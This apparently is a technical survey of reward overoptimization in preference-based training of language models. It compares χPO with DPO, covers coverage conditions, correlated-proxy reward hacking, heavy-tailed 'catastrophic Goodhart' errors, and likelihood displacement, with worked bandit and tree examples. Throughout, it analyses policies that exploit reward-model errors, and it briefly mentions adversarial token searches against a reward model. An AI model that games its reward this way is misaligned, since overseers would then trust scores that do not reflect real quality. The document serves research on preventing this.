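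Suppose we subtract β·C(π) from the learned reward. Errors can raise a policy's score by at most ε·√C(π), while the penalty lowers it by β·C(π), so the net gain from errors never exceeds ε²/(4β), however rare the arms the policy favours. This limits overoptimization, but the penalty also lowers the score of a good policy π* by β·C(π*). A smaller β reduces this penalty but raises the limit on the gain from errors, and the best β gives a loss of order ε·√C(π*).

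(This argument concerns errors that are small on average under the reference policy. Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the KL penalty for a different reason.)

### The χPO loss

DPO writes the reward in terms of the best policy. This does not work with a chi-squared penalty alone, because the best policy may give some arms a probability of exactly zero, and the rewards of those arms can't be recovered from their probabilities. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, and any positive weight on it changes the guarantee by at most a small constant.

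With the summed penalty, the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward becomes φ(z) = z + ln z. For a comparison that w won and l lost, the χPO loss is

−ln σ(clip[β·φ(π(w)/π0(w)) − β·φ(π(l)/π0(l))]),

where clip cuts off values outside ±2R and R is the largest possible true reward. Without the clipping, and with φ(z) = ln z, this is the DPO loss.

For large ratios, φ(z) is close to z, so under χPO an arm's ratio π(a)/π0(a) grows roughly in proportion to its reward, whereas under DPO it grows exponentially. χPO's penalty keeps the ratio below a constant times 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21, while the corresponding figure for KL is e²⁰.

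Applying both methods to the wrong reward r₂, with one prompt and n = 1,000, gives the following.

| β | π(a2), DPO | π(a2), χPO | True reward, DPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.311 | 0.282 |
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.470 | 0.437 |
| 0.072 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | over 0.999 | 0.024 | under 0.001 | 0.488 |

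At equal β, χPO is more conservative than DPO, so it does worse in the top two rows. However, χPO is safe over a wider range of β. Its true reward falls back to 0.25 only at β = 0.0005, whereas DPO's does so at 0.072. χPO can therefore use a small β when a second prompt needs one. With two prompts and a million comparisons, DPO at β = 1/ln n loses about 0.006 on average, and χPO at β = 0.001 loses about 0.00006.

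χPO never finds the excellent arm a1, and no method could from data that leave it out. It learns to choose a0, the best arm the data say anything about.

### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The coverage coefficient C(π) measures how well the comparisons cover the actions π picks. In the example, it is 2 for a policy that always picks a0 and 2n for one that always picks a1 or a2.

A method needs only single-policy coverage if its loss relative to a policy π* depends on C(π*) and no other policy's coefficient. It needs all-policy coverage if its guarantee depends on the largest coefficient among the policies it might return. DPO needs all-policy coverage, but χPO needs only single-policy coverage, so about C(π*)/δ² comparisons are enough for it to come within δ of π*, ignoring constants and the size of the policy class.

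χPO's guarantee has some fine print. The best β depends on C(π*), and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. A developer who simply sets β in proportion to 1/√n gets a loss of order C(π*)/√n instead of √(C(π*)/n). The constants grow exponentially with R, as in other results for the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee also requires preferences to come from a reward. When preferences can be cyclic, as in the four-arm IPO test, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with single-policy coverage alone.

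### How much of the failure comes from the setup

The two candidate rewards are chosen adversarially. Each assigns its highest value to an arm that almost never appears in the data, so the developer has to choose an arm without evidence. A reward table would not learn such values, because if a2 never appears, training leaves its entry at its initial value. The failure requires a reward model that generalises badly from seen arms to unseen ones.

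Neural networks do generalise, sometimes well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three arms in which the middle arm's reward is the average of the other two. Comparing the middle arm with one of the others therefore also determines the reward of the third, and DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best arm even when it is missing from the data. Whether missing arms are dangerous depends on how real reward models generalise, which neither example can establish.

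A developer could also ask for better data. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO reach the optimal policy if the reference gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C, a condition called global coverage. Without it, the policy these methods learn can be arbitrarily bad. With K possible answers, C is at least K, so relying on global coverage is hopeless for language models unless the network's structure helps.

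Song and colleagues also show that two-stage RLHF needs less coverage. If the learned rewards are at most R′ in size, the trained policy's KL is at most 2R′/β, and the reference has to cover only policies within that distance. This does not prevent RLHF from failing here, because at β = 0.05 and R′ = 1 the limit is 40 nats, while always choosing a2 has a KL of only ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats. They acknowledge that a policy can have a modest KL and still put exponentially more weight on some answers than the reference does, and they conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for ordinary RLHF.

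Several later papers seem to contradict this by proving strong results for KL. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty combined with explicit pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, and that a chi-squared penalty needs neither pessimism nor coverage. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism is unnecessary even with the KL penalty.

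The difference arises because these papers compare the learned policy with the best policy for the true reward minus the KL penalty, not for the true reward alone. In the four-arm example at β = 1, choosing r₂ instead of r₁ lowers this penalized objective by only 0.0007, although the policy's true reward is 0.19 below that of always choosing a0. At β = 0.05 the loss is 0.96, and the online bound that Wu and colleagues prove contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is again 485 million.

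The coverage these results require also changes with β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) defines coverage for the best policy under the penalty, and that policy depends on β. In the example, its coverage coefficient is 1.06 at β = 1 and about 1,830 at β = 0.05, where the best policy mostly picks the unseen a1. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient in this setting. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) reports that the best possible rate for such bandits is now known, and studies problems with many steps.

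### What new data and real training runs add

New comparisons would fix the problem by supplying the missing data. Once the policy starts producing a2, labellers can compare it with a0. If r₂ were right, a2 would win 62% of the time, but it wins 38%. At that rate, a2 would win more than half of 50 comparisons only about 3% of the time. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves in general that a learner who keeps collecting feedback needs no coverage assumption, again when the KL penalty counts towards the score.

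Sampling new answers without labeling them helps less. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL from 69 to 49. But when the learned reward is r₂, the added penalty has the same weakness as the original one.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the same kind of summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged each method's summaries against those in the dataset. The table shows the average win rate over three seeds.

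| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO far outperforms DPO when the penalty is weak or training is long, much as it does in the bandit. The experiment shows little benefit from χPO for a developer who can tune β and stop training on time.

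The experiment is also a weaker test of the chi-squared penalty than it appears. The ratios π(a)/π0(a) made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced z in φ with z^α, tried α = 1/4 and α = 1, and also varied the weight on the logarithm. DPO has no such parameters to tune. Huang and colleagues list α as 1.25 or 2.00 in their settings, which is presumably 1 + α. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used the chi-squared penalty itself, and the other five used a milder one with a weaker guarantee. *SquareχPO* (2025) later extended the method to preference labels that are corrupted or randomised for privacy.

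## Models that assume the reward's error instead of learning it

Enough comparisons of the right answers would fix every failure described so far, except the one where labellers preferred a confident biography. But more data of the same kind would only repeat the error if labellers favour a quality that doesn't make answers better, or if a developer writes a formula that measures the wrong thing. To study such errors on their own, researchers leave out the comparisons and the reward training. They write the learned reward as r̂ = r* + e, choose the error e themselves, and apply the closed-form policy from the three-arm bandit.

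Assuming the reward's error keeps the calculations short, but such a model can't be used to study where the error comes from. It shows only how a given error would affect the policy, and real reward models may have errors of a different kind.

### A fixed bias towards one rare output

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three outputs. The true reward of an output is its acceptability, the probability that it meets the user's need. The learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score, which could stand for length or a confident tone.

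| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reference policy has a true value of 0.743. Gans works out the case of unlimited optimisation, where the policy always picks output 3 and has a true value of 0.4. The closed-form policy at three finite penalties is as follows.

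| λ | Weight on KL | π(1) | π(2) | π(3) | Learned reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.310 | under 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The true reward peaks at 0.862 near λ = 29 and drops below the reference policy's value at about λ = 121. When optimisation is strong, a small error in ranking the top outputs is enough to cause this drop. Output 3 leads output 1 by only 0.02 in learned reward, but raising λ from 50 to 200 multiplies its odds against output 1 by e³, or about 20.

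More comparisons would make this worse. Suppose labellers judge outputs by the learned reward in the table and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They would then prefer output 3 to output 1 in 50.5% of comparisons. A reward estimated from a small sample would rank either output first about equally often, but as the sample grows, the estimate would converge on the wrong order, with output 3 first.

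### Correlated before optimisation, harmful after it

This learned reward would look accurate to a developer who tested it on outputs from the reference policy. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, because outputs 1 and 2 make up 98% of the sample and the reward ranks them correctly.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) follow this pattern to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under some base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring the correlation excludes absurd cases, such as a developer who maximises the negative of the true reward. Comparing against the base policy sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre policy doesn't count as reward hacking.

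By this definition, the policy hacks its reward at λ = 200 but not at λ = 50. Overoptimization starts well before hacking in this example, because at λ = 50 the true reward has already passed its peak but is still well above 0.743.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed parks its cars on the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic moving freely while everyone behind the parked cars waits indefinitely. The proxy was not learned from labellers' comparisons, so collecting more comparisons would not reduce its error.

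Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Let ρ be the correlation under the reference policy, let σ* and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards there, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence without the factor of 1/2 that Huang and colleagues use. For a bandit, the bound is

(gain in r*)/σ* ≥ (1/ρ)·[(gain in r̂)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The learned reward is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

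In the three-output example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.086 at λ = 50, and the actual gain is 0.107. At λ = 200 it allows a loss of up to 0.201, and the actual loss is 0.188. The bound is therefore nearly tight in this example, and it supports penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The evidence from language models is weaker. When a large reward model served as the true reward, the median true reward over five seeds was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of 0.27 among the KL runs.

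*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) assumes only that the absolute values of the reward's errors add up to at most δ for each prompt. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the same rewards. In the three-output example, the exact solution never gives output 3 less probability than output 1, because output 3 has the higher score. The policy's true value therefore cannot exceed 0.65 at any δ, which is lower than the reference policy's. The exact solution ignores the reference probabilities, which in this example are the only sign that output 3 is suspicious.

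### Independent Gaussian error

The opposite assumption is that the error is unrelated to quality. Suppose that, among answers from the reference policy, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of it and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s².

The closed-form policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

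exp(λ·r̂) = exp(λ·r*)·exp(λ·e).

The right side has one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the two stay independent. Multiplying a normal density of variance v by exp(λx) raises its mean by λv and leaves its variance unchanged. The average true reward therefore rises to λ and the average error to λs².

Shifting a normal distribution of variance v by m costs m²/(2v) nats. The total is λ²/2 + λ²s²/2, so KL = λ²(1 + s²)/2. Solving for λ gives

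true reward = √(2·KL/(1 + s²)),
learned reward = √(2·KL·(1 + s²)).

When s² = 1, the learned reward orders 75% of random pairs of answers correctly. At a KL of 4 nats, the learned reward is 4 and the true reward is 2, whereas optimising the true reward directly would give 2.83. At 16 nats, the three figures are 8, 4 and 5.66. The true reward is always half the learned reward, and both grow with the square root of the KL. This model explains why policies turn out worse than their scores suggest, but its true reward never peaks or declines.

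This lack of decline doesn't depend on the bell curve. As long as the error is independent of the true reward and exp(λ·e) has a finite average, the two factors separate as before, and the policy has exactly the true reward it would have at the same λ without error. The error only increases the policy's KL divergence. In a related theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that if the true reward is unbounded, and both it and an independent error have light tails, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty vanishes. The printed proof assumes its conclusion at one step, but the separation argument gives the result when the averages stay finite at every λ.

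If the true reward and the error are jointly normal but not independent, the average true reward still has no peak as λ increases. With covariance c between them, the average is λ(1 + c), which changes linearly with λ, rising if c is above −1 and falling if c is below −1. A covariance below −1 requires the error to have a larger variance than the true reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar result for a different kind of optimisation, which keeps only the answers whose learned reward exceeds a threshold m. When the true reward has the larger variance, its average among those answers grows in proportion to m, whatever the covariance. Yet its correlation with the learned reward among those answers shrinks towards zero. A developer who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that optimisation had stopped improving quality.

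Other kinds of dependence do more harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero whatever the true reward, but the error's variance is 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A very high threshold then selects ordinary answers with large errors over excellent answers with none. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but the correct limit is 1, because answers with a true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold than other ordinary answers do. Either way the gain is bounded, so an unbiased error with light tails doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement.

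### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if its probability of exceeding t eventually stays above e^(−at) for every positive a. Extreme values are still rare, but far more likely than under a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, for any target M and any ε above 0 there is another distribution with a mean above M whose KL divergence from the first is below ε.

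The proof moves a small amount of probability far into the tail. Let q(t) be the original probability of exceeding t, and raise it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean and increases the KL divergence from the original distribution by roughly (c/t)·ln(1/q(t)) nats. With a heavy tail, for any positive a, ln(1/q(t)) is below a·t once t is large enough, so the increase in KL divergence is below a·c, which can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small a.

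As an illustration, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 0.001 adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average learned reward, and the cost is

0.001·ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999·ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.020 nats.

If the policy puts some probability on errors of one billion, it can add the same 1,000 to the average with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. With a standard normal error, adding 1,000 would require 500,000 nats. When the error is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty of any strength fails to prevent this, because exp(λ·r̂) has an infinite average and the penalised objective has no maximum.

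The true reward barely changes in this example, since 99.9% of the policy's answers are distributed as before. Kwa and colleagues call the general pattern "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that it also applies to a language model that writes one token at a time. If the true reward has a light tail and the learned reward a heavy one, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward, a KL close to zero and no more true reward than the reference policy.

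In that result, further optimisation is wasted but does no harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by making large errors likely only where the true reward is small. With an error tail of 1/t² and an initial average true reward of 1, keeping only answers with a learned reward above 100 cuts that average to about 0.0001. With a tail of 1/t³, the average drops to about 0.000001. The lighter tail does more damage here because an error of a given size then occurs with an even smaller true reward. The link between error and true reward causes the decline, as it does in the three-output example, where every reward is below 1 and there is no tail.

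The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would find such a policy. An output with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² has about one chance in a million of appearing in a million samples, so the policy would have to reach it through less extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty more often leads to both high reward and high KL, which leaves room for real improvement. They expect problems when developers cap the KL or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. Once the learned reward is large, making the rare exploits more extreme raises it more than using the same amount of KL to improve quality.

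### The tails of real reward models

Whether these results apply to RLHF depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference policy.

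Samples of this size can detect some heavy tails. If the error exceeded t with probability 1/t², its median would be 1.4 and the largest of 16,000 draws would typically be above 100, an obvious outlier. But the samples can't rule out a tail that becomes heavy only among rarer texts, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacks on language models. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence that Starling can't be exploited for a large gain in reward at low KL, but it isn't proof, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

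In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the theory, they thickened the tail by raising each reward's absolute value to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these rewards with a KL penalty and judged it with a stronger reward model. The proxy reward generally kept rising, while the judge's score rose and then collapsed.

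The transformation leaves the order of all answers unchanged, so the altered reward would rank every held-out pair the same way as the original, and a ranking test could not have revealed the danger. The experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of the tails, because raising the reward to the eighth power also turns a reward of 2 into 256 while the weight on the penalty stays at 1. Some of the collapse may therefore come from stronger optimisation.

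Zhang and colleagues obtained steadier results by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. At order 2, it equals the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π) from the χPO analysis. In the one-in-a-million-million example, it is 13.8 nats, while KL is 0.02. With orders from 2 to 10, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. At orders above 1, a Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so at equal weight it also puts a stronger penalty on the policy.

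A further experiment used a policy trained to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that need not form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew thicker than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The rewards for an optimised policy's outputs can therefore have a heavier tail than the rewards for ordinary text. This doesn't confirm the theorem's condition, which concerns the tail under the reference policy. A tail can also be thicker than a normal distribution's without being heavy.

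### Measurements that could refute each assumption

The assumption of independent Gaussian error gives the most exact predictions. A developer with a trusted judge could score a sample of reference answers with both rewards and plot the average true reward at each level of learned reward. The points should lie on a straight line with slope 1/(1 + s²), and after optimisation the gain in true reward should be the same fraction of the gain in learned reward. The assumption is wrong if the true reward rises and then falls, as Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute such falls to dependence between error and quality, since the open reward models they measured had light tails, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but the same plot would help. In the three-output example, acceptability goes from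 0.6 to 0.9 and then down to 0.4 as the learned reward rises, so the plot would show the fault before any training if the sample included output 3.

If heavy tails are responsible, the average learned reward should rise much more than the median. In the illustration with errors above one million, the average error jumps from 2 to about 2,000, while the median stays at 1.4. If a policy's median learned reward has risen along with its average, the policy is not exploiting a few extreme outputs. Another test is to cap the reward. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of the reference answers would limit the error in that illustration to about 32 and remove nearly all of the false gain. It would not change the three-output example, because output 3 makes up 2% of the reference answers. A permanent cap can backfire where extreme true rewards matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system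 that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

If the labels have a fixed bias, the same labellers will keep preferring the over-optimised answers, and more of their comparisons won't move the peak. The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study disliked the heavily optimised summaries, so a bias they shared cannot explain that decline. Gao and colleagues got a higher gold reward from four times as much data, so more comparisons could remove at least part of the error in their setup. However, their labels came from the gold model itself, so the experiment could not test for human bias. Such a test needs a judge who can see what the labellers missed, such as an expert who checks the facts.

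## A tree of short sequences with a neural network policy

In the bandits so far, one arm stood for a whole answer. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same parameters produce every token. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model with both features that is small enough for every possible answer to be listed. The paper uses this model to show that DPO and similar methods can move probability to answers that appear in no comparison.

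### Twenty-seven paths and one comparison

The model is a tree in which the policy starts at one state and picks one of three actions, a0, a1 or a2, each leading to a different state. It picks twice more, and then the sequence ends. The tree has 13 states and 27 paths. A state represents the text written so far, and an action the next token. Below, 110 means the path a1, a1, a0. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its three choices, so a policy that picks the right action 80% of the time at each step completes the right path 51% of the time.

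Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper's main text, this stage uses the preferred path, but the appendix lists three demonstrations: 000, 110 and 222. A policy fine-tuned only on the preferred path would start with nearly all its probability on that path, so that probability could do little but fall. With three demonstrations, the preferred path starts near one third and has room to rise.

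Rafailov and colleagues then trained the policy on a single comparison, in which 110 beats 000, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Let h be the change since fine-tuning in the log-odds of 110 against 000, and β the weight on the KL penalty. Their version of IPO has a target of h = 1/β, twice the target in the IPO paper. At the three penalty weights they used (0.5, 0.1 and 0.01), this target is 2, 10 and 100. The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − βh), so SLiC stops increasing h once h reaches 1/β.

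Under all three losses, a large share of the probability ended up on a few paths outside the comparison, and the probability of the two compared paths could shrink substantially. The trends were similar at all three values of β. The DPO result is the least clear, because the preferred path kept much of its probability in one run at β = 0.1, and three repetitions were noisy too. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this variation as evidence that the loss has many solutions. Unstable training could also cause it, and the appendix does not give the network's size or learning rate. It would also help to separate path 222 from the other paths outside the comparison. The policy was trained to imitate path 222, so an increase in its probability is less worrying than an increase for a path that was never demonstrated.

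### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues explain the result with a matrix that has one row per comparison and one column per possible answer. Each row has +1 in the winner's column, −1 in the loser's and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a row by the vector of values ln(π(a)/π0(a)) gives h for that comparison. All three losses depend on the policy only through h, so they stay the same if the policy changes but every value of h does not.

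The tree's matrix has one row and 27 columns. The 27 probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves 26 free, and the comparison constrains one combination of them. The policy can therefore change in 25 independent ways without affecting its fit to the comparison. Real datasets also have far fewer comparisons than possible answers. The summarisation data that Rafailov and colleagues used has 92,000 comparisons, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹ different answers of 30 tokens.

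Their smallest example has one prompt, three answers and two contradictory comparisons, y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y1, which the IPO paper also printed, apparently by mistake. Any policy that gives y1 and y2 equal weight minimises the DPO loss, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) has the same loss as (0, 0, 1), which always gives the answer that no labeller saw. Strictly, h is undefined at (0, 0, 1) because it compares two zero probabilities, but (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999) has exactly the minimum loss. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), from which they adapted the argument, avoids this problem by using (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

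Their Proposition 1 generalises the example. It has two conditions:

1. Some non-zero change to the log-probabilities of answers in the data leaves every h unchanged.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible answer that is not in the data.

The loss then has infinitely many minima that assign probability to unseen answers. Given a policy that minimises the loss, we can lower the log-probabilities of seen answers without changing any h and give the freed probability to an unseen answer. The loss stays the same because no comparison involves that answer.

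The first condition always holds, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as the harder one to meet and suggest contradictory preferences as a way to meet it. Each row contains one +1 and one −1, so lowering the log-probability of every answer in the data by the same amount leaves every h unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) make this point for a single pair in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* and call the problem likelihood underdetermination.

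Contradictory labels give DPO's loss a minimum at a finite h. The tree has only one label, so the loss only approaches zero as h grows, and it can do so whether the preferred path has a probability of 90% or 0.1%. IPO's loss does have a minimum at a finite h in the tree. At β = 0.5, if both paths start at one third, the loss is at its minimum with 60% on the preferred path and 8% on the rejected one. It is also at its minimum with 6% and 0.8%, which leaves 93% for the other 25 paths.

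This seems odd, since DPO derives from an objective with a KL penalty that covers all answers. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as the seen ones, the best policy under this second objective cuts every seen answer to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Suppose the reference policy gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and labellers compare only the first two. The best policy under the second objective gives them probabilities of about 0.15, 0.15 and 0.71, and has the same DPO loss as the reference policy.

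Two-stage RLHF also leaves the rewards of unseen answers undetermined, but its KL penalty applies to those answers too, so an unseen answer gains much probability only if the reward model overrates it.

### Why training would move that way

The matrix shows that bad minima exist. Whether training reaches one depends on how the policy's parameters are arranged.

If each of the 13 states had its own three scores, a gradient step on the tree's comparison would raise the score of a1 and lower that of a0 by equal amounts at the start state. At each later state on path 110, it would raise the score of the action that the path takes. Every factor in the preferred path's probability would increase, so DPO on this table of scores could never make that path less likely. The same holds for a bandit trained on one comparison.

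At the opposite extreme, a policy ignores the state and uses the same three action probabilities at every step. Path 110 contains a1 twice and a0 once, and path 000 contains a0 three times. Favouring 110 over 000 therefore means raising the probability of a1 and lowering that of a0 at every step, including the last, even though 110 ends in a0. If the three actions start out equally likely, the path probabilities change as follows.

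| h | 110 (preferred) | 000 (rejected) | 111 (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | 0.775 |

The preferred path gains a little probability and then collapses, while most of the probability goes to a path that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the comparison. IPO would stop at the second row with β = 0.5 and at the last row with β = 0.1. A recurrent network can tell states apart, so it falls between the two extremes, depending on how similar its internal summaries of different states are.

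In a bandit, the preferred and rejected arms share one set of probabilities, so raising one while lowering the other leaves the scores of the remaining arms unchanged. In the tree, where an answer is built step by step, some states lie only on the rejected path. Lowering a0's probability there raises the scores of the other actions in proportion to their current probabilities. If a0 has a probability of 1%, a1 has 89% and a2 has 10%, the step raises a1's score about nine times as much as a2's, so the most likely action becomes more dominant. In language models, this is called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that it does more harm when the rejected answer was already unlikely, and that sampling answers from the current policy therefore reduces it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026)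 traces it to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses shared parameters in real language models. It finds that the probability of preferred answers can fall during training, which it calls likelihood displacement, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and a vector that summarises the text so far. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the summary vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector, which raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

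A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that raising the summary by 1 changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. Training the policy to prefer "No" to "Never" then raises the summary, because the score of "No" falls less than that of "Never". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, raising the summary by 2 lowers "No" to 25% and "Never" to 0.2%, and raises "Yes" to 75%.

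Razin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to harmless variants such as "yes". For longer answers, they derived a score for how similarly a model represents the two answers internally. Training on pairs with high scores made preferred answers much less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) fits this account. In its experiments, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers with similar meaning, but hardly affected unrelated ones.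 The combined side effects of many such steps could make a preferred answer less likely.

### The same losses on Pythia models

The tree accompanies a much larger set of experiments with Pythia, a family of open language models. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained each with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

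For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. A curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to ordinary RLHF described the win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL did about as well. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL at the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The win rate fell least with IPO, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

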